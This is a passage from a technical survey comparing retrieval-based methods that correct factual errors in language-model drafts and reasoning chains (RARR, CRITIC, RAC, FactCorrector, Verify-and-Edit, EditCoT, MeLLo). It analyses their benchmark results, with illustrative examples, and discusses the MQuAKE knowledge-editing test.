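| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning chains | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning chains | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
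| Reasoning chains | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |

EFEC had the highest attribution on both tests, but largely because it deleted text. One draft named the judge who headed India's seventh central pay commission and gave 2014 as the year the commission started and 2016 as the year of its report. EFEC reduced this to one fully supported sentence about the 2014 start, dropping the judge and the report. RARR corrected 2016 to 2015 and changed nothing else. EFEC was trained on single sentences, so testing it on longer passages was unfair, and LaMDA was not designed to preserve a draft either.

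RARR leads in the overall score in large part because it changes little of the text. An editor that changed nothing and only attached RARR's sources would have 100% preservation and the "before" attribution, for an overall score of 52.3 on the factual answers and 39.4 on the reasoning chains. Those scores already beat EFEC and LaMDA by a wide margin, and RARR scores only 4.7 and 6.5 points higher.

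After editing, more than two thirds of the sentences in the reasoning chains still lacked full support from the sources. One reason is that such chains contain claims like "Video games require electricity", which are so obvious that few web pages state them. RARR also tends to keep a claim when it finds no support, which is right for obvious truths but leaves invented claims in the text. Much better results were possible, at least on factual answers. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of those by hand until every sentence had support, preservation was still 88%, for an overall score of 93.6.

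The size of the editing model mattered too. The automatic attribution score on factual answers rose by 9.3 points with the full PaLM, but by 4.0 when a 62-billion-weight version wrote both the questions and the edits. Most of that difference came from the smaller editor, since the score still rose by 8.7 when the small model wrote only the questions.

### Homer Simpson's fingers

One StrategyQA question asks whether Homer Simpson needs two hands' worth of fingers to count to five. PaLM generated a draft in which he has five fingers and two hands, and therefore needs only one hand. According to an article RARR found, he has only four fingers, so RARR changed the 5 to a 4 but left the conclusion unchanged. The edited text is now inconsistent, because four fingers on one hand are not enough to count to five.

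This happens because RARR compares the draft with web pages, and no page is likely to discuss how many hands Homer Simpson needs to count to five, so RARR found nothing to contradict the conclusion. RARR doesn't check whether each sentence still follows from the ones before it. The problem doesn't show up in the scores either, because attribution went up and the edit changed only one character, which kept character preservation at about 0.99.

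The chain of thought about the British prime minister's spouse could go wrong in the same way. After a search, RARR would replace Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham in the first sentence, but it would change the conclusion only if PaLM happened to generate a question directly about who is married to the prime minister.

Gao and colleagues also measured the effect on final answers by giving PaLM each question with the edited text and having it extract an answer. Accuracy rose by roughly 5% on the factual questions, where correcting a single name or date is often enough. On StrategyQA it fell with all three editors, by up to 2.6%. On 150 passages, that is a gain of seven or eight answers and a loss of at most four. The fall on StrategyQA may be chance, but there is no sign that better-sourced reasoning led to better answers there.

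The researchers suspected that misleading search results were partly to blame, along with conclusions that had not been updated to match the edits. For example, one draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* premiered on NBC in 1988. RARR changed the network to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, because it had found a page inviting people to watch the series there.

Updating everything that depends on a corrected fact is still hard in 2026. The survey *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes simulations by Retinraj in which two models had to repair a plan after one fact changed. Checking only the direct uses of that fact often left the plan wrong, because a later decision could depend on an earlier one without mentioning the fact. Both models did better when they also followed the links between decisions, but they could still miss a decision if the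 record lacked the link.

Another option is to throw the old reasoning away. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, have a model collect source passages step by step, and then answer in a fresh call that contains only the question and the passages. A wrong intermediate conclusion can still send the search in the wrong direction, but it can't reach the answer directly. Diehl and Lim tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks. Word overlap with the correct answer was 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than when the model answered at the end of its own reasoning. The method gives up what RARR was built to protect, which is the original text. (Verify-and-Edit takes a middle course by editing the reasoning and then having the model answer again.)

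### Queries that repeat the claim

RARR turns a draft's claims into questions before it searches, because searching for a claim directly can return sources that repeat it. One draft contained the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." When Gao and colleagues used this sentence as the query, they found an article that repeated the claim about California. PaLM generated the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", which does not presuppose an answer. Searching with that question led to a newer article, which said South Carolina had replaced California as the top producer.

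The newer article may well have been the wrong one, since US government crop statistics have put California far ahead for years. A neutral query is more likely to reveal a disagreement, but it can't determine which claim is correct.

The two kinds of query produce similar scores. On factual answers, the overall automatic score was 68.1 with questions and 67.8 with sentences, and on reasoning chains sentences scored slightly higher, 61.2 to 60.0. Similar scores would be expected if echoes are common, because a page that repeats the draft supports it without any edit, which helps both attribution and preservation. Sentences also work well as queries when they resemble text on the web, and PaLM's factual answers read much like Wikipedia. With Wikipedia excluded from the results, questions led by 64.3 to 60.3.

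This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that sentence queries did better than the original question. A new question can be as specific as a sentence. For example, "When was the first laptop invented?" is about the same fact as "The first laptop was invented in 2000" but leaves out the wrong date.

A slanted search sometimes does very little harm. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a small Llama 3.1 model write three imaginary fact-checking passages for each of 500 claims, one arguing for the claim, one arguing against it and one balanced, and used them as search queries. Only 42% of all the documents found by the "for" and "against" searches turned up in both, yet the system's final verdicts hardly changed.

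In other tests the harm was large. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and let models search them to answer a question. In one condition, the user first suggested a wrong answer. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points and the share of its searches that found any evidence against the suggestion by 41 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the opposing evidence as often as before but still lost 15 points, so a better query would not have been enough for that model. The worlds are far smaller and tidier than the web, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But a draft containing an error resembles a wrong suggestion, so a model that searches to check its own draft may have the same problem.

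### CRITIC and RAC

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a new answer instead of making a small edit. The model answers with a chain of thought, searches Google for evidence about that answer and writes a critique. It then answers again with the critique in its prompt, for up to three rounds. Because the model rewrites both its reasoning and its conclusion, a corrected fact can change the conclusion.

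On 500 questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rose from 32.7% exact match with a single chain of thought to 40.3% when it reconsidered its answers using search. It reached only 33.1% when it had to make up its own evidence instead of searching, so almost all of the gain came from the search rather than from having the model reconsider.

In *RAC*, Li and Flanigan (2024) returned to editing but made it much more efficient. Their system splits a draft into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It searches once, corrects the facts against the results and rewrites the draft to match. The query is the original task, so an error in the draft can't bias the search. However, the single search has to find all the evidence, which is a weakness on multi-hop questions.

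On short biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Wikipedia supported 78.9% of the facts before correction, 79.6% after RARR, 85.2% after CRITIC and 88.2% after RAC. When the model had already used retrieved documents to write the draft, support started at 93.4%, and RARR lowered it to 85.5% and CRITIC to 92.0%. An editor working on a mostly correct draft has few errors to fix and many chances to add new ones. RAC avoided this by first labelling each fact true, false or not mentioned in the documents, and correcting only the false ones. It raised support to 93.7%.

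RAC took 3.9 times as long as drafting with retrieval and no correction. CRITIC took 10 times as long as that baseline, and RARR, which searches separately for every question, took 70 times as long.

### FactCorrector

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, IBM Research, January 2026) also starts from atomic facts, but weighs all the evidence together. The system rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, replacing pronouns with names. A language model writes a Google query for each fact, and the system collects the results. It then builds a graph with a node for every fact and every retrieved passage. A link between a passage and a fact, or between two passages, means that one supports or contradicts the other, and each link has a probability.

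From this graph the system computes the probability that each fact is true. Facts start at 0.5. Passages start higher, at 0.99 if they come from a reliable source. A fact that ends above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one at exactly 0.5 as unverified, usually because no passage bears on it. A language model then receives the draft, the false and unverified facts, and every passage linked to a false fact. Its job is to correct the false facts and drop the unverified ones. The system scores each version by its factual precision:

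precision = number of supported facts / number of facts

It keeps a new version only if precision has risen, and repeats the process until precision reaches a set threshold or stops improving.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared FactCorrector with CRITIC, RAC and two simple baselines. In one baseline a model rewrites the answer from its stored knowledge, and in the other it rewrites the answer using passages retrieved for the question. RARR was not in the comparison. The main test, VELI5, consists of explanations for lay readers, half of them popular answers from a Reddit forum and half of them answers in which a language model had planted errors. Average precision on 200 of these, with four different models running the systems, was:

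| System | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| CRITIC | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| RAC | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rewrite from stored knowledge | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Rewrite from one search | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FactCorrector | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector gained 0.21 on average, compared with about 0.17 for each of the other systems except CRITIC. But with three of the four models, rewriting the answer from stored knowledge did almost as well or slightly better. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the Reddit answers in training.

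The comparison also favours FactCorrector, because FactCorrector finds errors and chooses which version to keep using the same program that measured precision.

A human check of 30 corrected answers is more informative. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the false facts and left 26.4% insufficiently corrected. It preserved only 60.9% of the facts that were already correct and lost 27.7% of them. FactCorrector therefore still has the problem that RARR's preservation measure was meant to catch. Precision can't detect this problem because dropping a true fact does not count as an error.

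A test on 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages, leads to the same conclusion. Because the claims were true, the systems should have left them unchanged. With Llama, a judge model rated only 60% of FactCorrector's outputs as having the same meaning as the original claim, compared with 77% for RAC. With Mixtral, both systems scored 87%.

FactCorrector deals more directly with RARR's dependence on single snippets than with its other weaknesses. RARR takes one snippet at a time and edits whenever it finds a disagreement, so it could replace the correct channel because of a page about reruns. In FactCorrector's graph, pages that name NBC would count against the MeTV page. This takes a lot of computation because the system may have to compare every fact with every passage, which means up to 500 calls to a language model for 10 facts and 50 passages.

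FactCorrector also removes claims it can't verify, which RARR would keep. This removes invented claims but shortens answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured this loss across 916 answers. Removing every claim that failed a check left 62% of the claims, while trying to rewrite those claims first left 79%.

FactCorrector makes less progress on slanted queries. It still writes each query from the claim it is checking, so a query may repeat the claim, depending on how the model words it. The graph can weigh contradicting passages only if the search finds some.

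The Homer Simpson problem remains open. FactCorrector links passages to facts and to other passages, but it does not link the facts in an answer to one another. Marking "Homer has five fingers on each hand" as false would therefore not lower the probability of "Homer needs only one hand to count to five". With no web page on the subject, the conclusion would probably stay at 0.5, and the system would delete the answer to the question instead of correcting it. The rewriting model receives the whole text and might detect that the conclusion no longer follows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test this, as none of their tests used chains of reasoning. Their other long texts were biographies and answers about history.

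## Verify-and-Edit: repairing the reasoning and answering again

RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers but left the conclusion that depended on it unchanged. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by correcting the model's reasoning first and then having the model answer again. To save work, it searches only when several sampled answers disagree, which suggests that the model is unsure. This can miss facts that have changed since training, because a model can give the same outdated answer every time.

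### From five samples to one repaired chain

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) with its weights unchanged. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-3 writes five chains of thought, each ending in an answer, as in self-consistency.
2. If a majority of the samples agree on an answer, the system returns that answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, the system takes a chain that leads to the most common answer, and GPT-3 writes a checking question for each of its sentences.
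4. The system searches for each checking question. A small embedding model keeps the three sentences closest in meaning to the question, except with Google, where the system uses the top search results.
5. GPT-3 answers each checking question from the retrieved text, and its answer replaces the original sentence.
6. GPT-3 reads the original question with the repaired chain and gives a new final answer.

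The test in step 2 combined the number of matching answers with the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its chains, and the resulting score had to reach 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Where these probabilities are unavailable, the test can use the count alone.

The prompt in step 3 includes the original question, which keeps the checking questions relevant. Suppose someone asks for the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the chain wrongly gives John Kennedy as that president. The useful checking question is "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?" A question about Kennedy's birthday would check the same sentence but wouldn't help find the right president.

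In step 5, the system keeps the order of the chain's reasoning steps and replaces the facts, because Zhao and colleagues had noticed that the logic of a chain was usually sound even when its facts were wrong. They decided against pasting the retrieved sentences into the chain because such sentences are often long and full of irrelevant detail.

### Why the model has to answer again

One reasoning chain included the claim that the footballer John Nyskohus had played for a Norwegian team, Odd Greenland. Verify-and-Edit used the question "What team did John Nyskohus play for?" to find a text showing that he had played for Adelaide City, and corrected the sentence. Suppose the original question had been which country his team was in. Correcting only that sentence would leave a chain that starts with Adelaide City and still ends with "The answer is Norway." Verify-and-Edit drops the old answer,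 so the model can use the corrected sentence to answer "Australia."

Sometimes the second attempt also fixes an error that isn't factual. One question asked which brand's comic character inspired a song on the 1977 album by the band Suicide. GPT-3 answered "Spider-Man", which is the wrong character and isn't a brand. The search showed that the song was about Ghost Rider, another Marvel Comics character. Given the repaired chain, GPT-3 answered "Marvel Comics", whereas replacing "Spider-Man" with "Ghost Rider" in the original answer would still have left it wrong.

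When GPT-3 answers again, it can also ignore a sentence that no longer matters. When asked which show, other than *Hello Ross*, Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016, GPT-3 first named Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show* and added that Fallon hosts it. The search results led to the first sentence being corrected to *Chelsea Does* and confirmed the second, which was true but now irrelevant. GPT-3 then gave the correct answer, *Chelsea Does*.

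In that example, the corrected first sentence already contained the answer, but the chain about the British prime minister's spouse is harder. A search should correct its first sentence to name Andy Burnham, but the next checking question may still be about Keir Starmer's wife, and the search will confirm that marriage. The model would then have to supply Marie-France van Heel's name from stored knowledge. This can happen because the method writes its checking questions from the original sentences and doesn't revise later sentences after correcting an earlier one.

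### Results on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and FEVER

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of multi-hop questions because existing datasets did not train systems to reason through complex questions or explain their answers. A typical question is "What band did Antony King work with that formed in 1985 in Manchester?" (the answer is Simply Red). Each question comes with the Wikipedia paragraphs needed to answer it, mixed with distracting ones.

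Zhao and colleagues tested on a harder set of questions called Adversarial HotpotQA. Xi Ye and Greg Durrett built it in 2022 by running an older GPT-3 on 1,000 questions and sampling 125 that it answered correctly and 125 that it answered incorrectly. They kept two supporting paragraphs and two distracting ones per question, and cut each paragraph to its relevant sentences.

2WikiMultihopQA also has multi-hop questions, generated by applying logical rules to Wikidata's triples. Many, such as "Who is the spouse of the director of film Alive (1993 Film)?", resemble the question about the prime minister. The test used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the dataset.

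FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. For example, the evidence is insufficient for the claim that Christopher Gadsden named the Gadsden flag, because the flag is named after him but there is no information about who named it. Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 claims so that GPT-3 with a single chain of thought would get exactly half right.

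The table shows exact-match scores for the first two tests and the percentage of correct labels for FEVER. DrQA is an older question-answering system, used here only to find passages.

| Method | Adversarial HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 23.1 | 16.9 | 46.8 |
| One chain of thought | 31.8 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Self-consistency | 31.2 | 27.7 | 52.0 |
| Verify-and-Edit, Wikipedia | 35.7 | 33.1 | 53.6 |
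| Verify-and-Edit, DrQA | 36.0 | 31.1 | 53.3 |
| Verify-and-Edit, Google | 37.7 | 33.6 | 53.9 |
| Verify-and-Edit, dataset's own paragraphs | 56.8 | 37.2 | – |

On the two multi-hop tests, self-consistency did no better than a single chain, so the gains came from the edits rather than the extra samples. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain with Google was 59 questions. The method edited only about 40% of answers, so at most about 400 could have changed. With so few changes, chance alone would produce a gain that large less than 1% of the time.

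The gain on FEVER is only 19 claims and could be due to chance. For example, if the edits corrected 59 answers and made 40 correct ones wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues expected a smaller gain on FEVER because it needs fewer reasoning steps.

The size of the HotpotQA set is slightly uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report 250 questions, but each question would then be worth 0.4 points, and several of the scores are not multiples of 0.4. All seven scores would fit a set of 308 questions. The gain with Google is 16 questions if the set had 250 and 20 if it had 308.

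Two volunteers also compared the reasoning for 50 HotpotQA questions without knowing which method had produced it. They judged Verify-and-Edit's chain more factual 53% of the time and self-consistency's 17%, with ties for the rest. This agrees with the main result, but the volunteers often disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

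### What "3.8x" compares

Zhao and colleagues report a "3.8x accuracy improvement" over similar methods on HotpotQA. This doesn't mean that Verify-and-Edit got 3.8 times as many answers right. The figure compares its gain over self-consistency with that of ReAct, an earlier method that alternates reasoning with searches:

6.5 points / 1.7 points = 3.8

Verify-and-Edit scored 37.7% and ReAct 35.1%, but even these scores are not directly comparable. ReAct's score comes from its own paper, which used a different model (PaLM), the full HotpotQA test instead of the harder selection, and Wikipedia instead of Google. With Wikipedia, Verify-and-Edit gained 4.5 points, which would make the ratio 2.6.

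On FEVER, however, ReAct gained more over self-consistency (up to 4.2 points) than Verify-and-Edit did (1.9 points). The ratios therefore aren't enough to determine which method is better without testing both on the same questions with the same model and search engine.

### How much better retrieval could help

Verify-and-Edit gained 25.6 points on HotpotQA when it used the dataset's own paragraphs as evidence, about four times its gain with Google. The model, the prompts and the rule for when to edit were the same in both cases, so most of the gain possible on this test was lost because Google search supplied less useful evidence.

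Matching 56.8% with a real search engine would be difficult, though. The dataset's paragraphs were certain to include the needed facts, and Ye and Durrett had already removed most of the other text. With a search engine, the system has to find the right pages among millions and then pick out the right sentences.

Better evidence helped much less on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the dataset's paragraphs raised the score from 33.6% with Google to 37.2%. Nearly two thirds of the answers were still marked wrong even though the supporting text was available. Some of these may be correct but worded differently, which exact match rejects. Others may be wrong because the checking questions followed a wrong first step, as in the Starmer example. Evidence can't help when the samples agree on a wrong answer, because the system then doesn't search for any.

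### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Using agreement to decide when to search assumes that a model's errors vary from sample to sample. This was mostly true on HotpotQA, where few wrong answers had high agreement. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold so that the system edited more answers, accuracy peaked at a threshold near 3 and then fell. Beyond that point, most of the additional edits were to answers that were already correct, and irrelevant search results could make them wrong. Checking every answer would therefore introduce some errors, at least with the search tools they used.

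A majority also means less when there are few possible answers. On a yes/no question, five samples always produce a majority, so requiring only a majority would never trigger a search. With FEVER's three labels, it would trigger one only when the samples split two, two and one. For questions with a fixed set of answers, Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, therefore required all five samples to agree.

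On open questions, the reasoning can also reveal errors that counting answers misses. Asked about the nationality of an actor in *Hostage for a Day*, GPT-4 answered "American" four times and "Canadian" once. The majority was wrong, but the reasoning chains disagreed about who the actor was, which was a warning sign.

To use such signs, Xu and colleagues combined the agreement between answers with the agreement between chains:

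score = (A + R) / 2, where A = 2 × (a − 2.5) / 5

Here a is the number of samples, out of five, that give the most common answer. R measures how consistent the responses are with one another. For each pair of responses, an entailment model finds the sentence in one that best supports each sentence in the other. The pair's score is the level of support for the least supported sentence. R is the average over all pairs and lies between −1 and 1. On open questions, a total below 0 marks the answer as suspect.

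Xu and colleagues replaced the simple count in Verify-and-Edit with this score, using GPT-4's answers and the datasets' own paragraphs. Accuracy rose by another 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, the new score flagged 68 wrong answers that the count had not, but also 53 correct ones. Some of these 53 were false alarms by the entailment model, and in others the chains reached the same correct answer through different reasoning.

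The combined score still can't detect a unanimous error on an open question. If all five answers match, A is 1, and R is always above −1, so the total can't fall below 0. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied would therefore pass this test too.

Outdated facts are especially likely to cause such errors. Adding a second model helped in Tan and colleagues' study, but it would not correct the answer about the prime minister if both models were trained before July 2026.

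*Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on MQuAKE, a test of multi-hop questions about facts that have been changed. Verify-and-Edit's agreement rule triggered an edit in only 37% of cases. Every question depends on at least one changed fact, so nearly all the answers it left alone would have been outdated, and even perfect retrieval could not have corrected them.

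The changes in this test are fictional, and some contradict well-known facts, such as who wrote the Harry Potter books. A model may be less certain about a minor official, so the trigger might work more often on ordinary updates.

### EditCoT: checking the chain against new facts

Wang and colleagues' own method, EditCoT, triggered an edit in 95% of the same cases. The model answers once and writes a chain of thought to explain its answer, and the system uses each step to search a collection of updated facts. The model then classifies what the search finds as contradicting the chain, supporting it or unrelated to it. A contradiction triggers an edit, and agreement isn't used. A second model, called the editor, rewrites the chain, and the system checks the new version for further conflicts. Finally, the original model answers from the edited chain.

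One question asks which sport is associated with John Farrell's employer. The original chain names the Boston Red Sox and concludes that the sport is baseball. A fictional update moves Farrell to FC Groningen, a Dutch football club. The editor changes the employer in the first step to FC Groningen and the sport in the second step to football. Verify-and-Edit can miss this kind of change in the Starmer chain, because the second step has to change when the first one does.

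Only the editor needs training, and the main model stays frozen. To make training examples, Wang and colleagues had the model write several reasoning chains for each HotpotQA question, one using Wikipedia and the others partly from its stored knowledge. When the chains diverged and led to conflicting answers, they provided an example of an old chain, a new fact and a corrected chain. Wang and colleagues collected 459 examples for Llama 3 8B and trained the editor on 80% of them. The editor learns how to revise a chain, so it doesn't need retraining for each new fact.

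Training the editor raised EditCoT's score with Llama from 29.7% to 40.3% on 300 MQuAKE questions. The editor can also work with a closed model. On a sample of the same size, GPT-4o scored 45.0% with the Llama editor, compared with 12.0% when it received only the question and retrieved facts.

EditCoT with Llama answered only 35.4% of the full set of 3,000 questions correctly, so most of the edits it triggered did not lead to a correct answer. The comparison with the agreement rule is uneven because EditCoT has the updated facts before it decides whether to edit. This requires a search for every question, which Verify-and-Edit was designed to avoid. Every question in this test also needs an edit, so a system that always edited would score 100%, compared with EditCoT's 95%.

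Questions that the updates did not affect give a better measure of false alarms. Llama answered 65.2% of these correctly before any updates and 59.7% with EditCoT. Simply adding retrieved facts to the prompt lowered the score to 34.3%. EditCoT's conflict check, which decides when to edit, also helps when every question needs an update. When Wang and colleagues removed it, EditCoT's score on the 300 MQuAKE questions fell from 40.3% to 32.3%.

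The Farrell question shows how a false alarm can undo a correct edit. After the editor fixed the chain, the search returned an unrelated fact about another Dutch club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, which the test associates with baseball. The model classified this fact as a contradiction, so the editor changed Farrell's club to AGOVV Apeldoorn, and the answer went back to baseball. Wang and colleagues found only one or two such cases among the 200 they inspected.

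A more common failure was that the chain never mentioned the changed fact. One question asked for the origin of the sport played by the Slovenian club NK Nafta Lendava, and the fictional update moved football's origin from England to Hong Kong. The model's chain gave the club's location instead of the sport's origin, so the search found no matching update and EditCoT left the chain unchanged.

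## A store of corrected facts: MeLLo and the MQuAKE test

EditCoT looks for changed facts only after the model has finished its chain of thought. An earlier method, MeLLo, checks each step against a store of corrected facts before the model writes the next one. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced both MeLLo and the test that supplied EditCoT's questions.

Zhong and colleagues opened with the question of who is married to the British prime minister. The office had recently passed from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak (with Liz Truss briefly in between), so the answer had changed from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. Earlier tests of methods for updating a model mostly checked whether it could repeat the new fact and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. A model could pass both checks and correctly name Sunak as prime minister, but still give Carrie Johnson as the prime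 minister's wife. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted an update as successful only if the answers that depend on it also changed.

### How MQuAKE works

Each question comes from a chain of two to four Wikidata triples, in which the object of one triple is the subject of the next. An edit replaces one object, for example:

(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak)

Zhong and colleagues kept a chain only if GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall each of its original facts separately. They then used GPT-3.5 to write three versions of each question, and a system gets credit if it answers any of them correctly.

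The larger part of the test, MQuAKE-CF, uses invented ("counterfactual") edits, which no model can have learned in training. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. In reality the creator is Andrew Stanton, the employer is Pixar and the city is Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. To reach the new answer, Beijing, the model has to combine both edits with the true fact that Watt worked for that university. The full set has 9,218 questions, but most experiments use a subset of 3,000.

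The other part, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, which Zhong and colleagues found by comparing two copies of Wikidata. Most differences only changed how the database classifies things, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work", so they picked six relations, such as head of government, whose changes usually reflected real events. This gave 1,868 questions with one edit each, but many questions share an edit. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, counted only 96 different edits in MQuAKE-T, compared with 2,786 in the 3,000 invented cases.

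### Weight editing: facts the model can repeat but not use

Zhong and colleagues first tested three weight-editing methods. ROME finds a layer where the model appears to store a fact and changes one weight matrix there so that the model links the subject to the new object. MEMIT spreads changes over several layers, which lets it insert many facts at once. MEND trains a second network that takes the weight change ordinary training would make and turns it into a more targeted one.

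The results for GPT-J on MQuAKE-CF, with each question's edits made separately, were (in %):

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, direct answer | Multi-hop questions, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The first row shows the unedited model's score on the original answers, and the other rows show the edited models' scores on the new ones. After MEMIT, GPT-J could recall 96.2% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them. Before editing, it could recall every fact in the original chains but correctly answered only 40.5% of the questions. GPT-J was therefore already poor at combining facts, but that can't explain most of the drop to 7.0%.

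The gap was even wider for real changes. ROME and MEMIT both inserted every edit in MQuAKE-T, yet the edited models answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. With one, accuracy rose to 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT, and MEND reached 38.2%. Writing out the intermediate fact evidently helps the model use it. When Zhong and colleagues inserted the edits for all 1,868 questions together, MEND fell to 4.6% and MEMIT to zero.

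Part of the explanation is where the edit sits in the model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, studied ROME on two-step questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" A model that answers directly tends to identify the building in its earlier layers and look up the country in later ones. If an edit changes which building is tallest but sits in a late layer, the model retrieves the new building too late to use it in the second lookup. With the edit in layer 5 of GPT-J, accuracy was 28.3% when the edited fact was the first step and 3.9% when it was the second. With the edit in layer 20, accuracy was 3.3% and 10.0%, respectively.

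Copying each edit into six layers raised the average from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the new fact then also appeared in answers where it didn't belong. The share of neighbouring facts the model still got right fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became repetitive.

Even the high recall scores that weight editing often gets may be inflated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examined tests that give the model the correct earlier tokens as it produces an answer, so one wrong token can't lead to others. When the models had to write the whole answer unaided, every method did worse.

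### MeLLo, step by step

MeLLo leaves the weights alone. It turns each edit into a sentence using a template, such as "The name of the current head of the United Kingdom government is Andy Burnham", and stores the sentence's embedding. A prompt with four worked examples then leads the frozen model through a loop:

1. The model writes the first simple question it needs to answer.
2. It gives a tentative answer from its stored knowledge.
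3. The system retrieves the sentence in the store that is closest in meaning to the simple question.
4. The model decides whether this sentence contradicts its tentative answer. If so, it takes the answer from the sentence. Otherwise it keeps its own.
5. The model uses the result to write the next simple question, and repeats the process until it can answer the original one.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital city of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse?" and an invented edit that makes Jared Kushner a Canadian citizen:

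| Simple question | Tentative answer | Closest stored fact | Contradiction? | Answer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron. | No | Jared Kushner |
| What is the country of citizenship of Jared Kushner? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada. | Yes | Canada |
| What is the capital city of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital city of United States is Seattle. | No | Ottawa |

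The search always returns a stored fact, so the model has to recognise when that fact is irrelevant. Here it correctly ignored the facts about the Camerons and Seattle. If it had missed the edit about Kushner's citizenship, the last question would have been about the United States, and the answer would have been Seattle.

This order of steps solves a problem that Verify-and-Edit had with the prime minister's spouse. Once MeLLo has replaced Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham, the next question is about Burnham's wife instead of Starmer's.

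### What happens as the store grows

The number of questions in the table is how many have their edits in the store (or in the weights) at the same time. Scores are the percentage of multi-hop questions answered correctly. The weight-editing row uses GPT-J and shows the better earlier method for each part of the test, which was MEMIT for invented edits and MEND for real changes.

| Method | Invented, 1 question | Invented, 100 | Invented, 3,000 | Real, 1 question | Real, 100 | Real, 1,868 |
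|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing, GPT-J | 11.8 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 38.2 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 20.3 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 85.5 |

MeLLo did better than weight editing with the same model at every store size, and using GPT-3.5 increased its lead. On invented edits, though, its score with GPT-3.5 fell from 52.1% to 30.9% as the store grew.

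Accuracy fell mainly because the right facts became harder to find. A question can depend on up to four edits, and the share of questions for which MeLLo retrieved all of them fell from 88.1% to 59.7%. A proportional fall in accuracy, to about 35%, would account for most of the drop.

Finding the facts was not enough, however. Even if all of MeLLo's correct answers came from questions for which it had found every edit, it answered at most 59% of those questions correctly with the small store and 52% with the large one. (Zhong and colleagues give 73.1%, which is too high to fit these scores and probably dates from before they corrected the test.)

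On real changes, the score fell only from 91.1% with one fact in the store to 85.5% with the full store. The full store holds just 96 different facts, and each question needs only one of them. The starting score is inflated because a store with a single fact returns the right one for every search. GPT-J's score fell from 85.9% to 30.7% with the same 96 facts, so a weaker model can have trouble even with a small store.

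### Errors in the test

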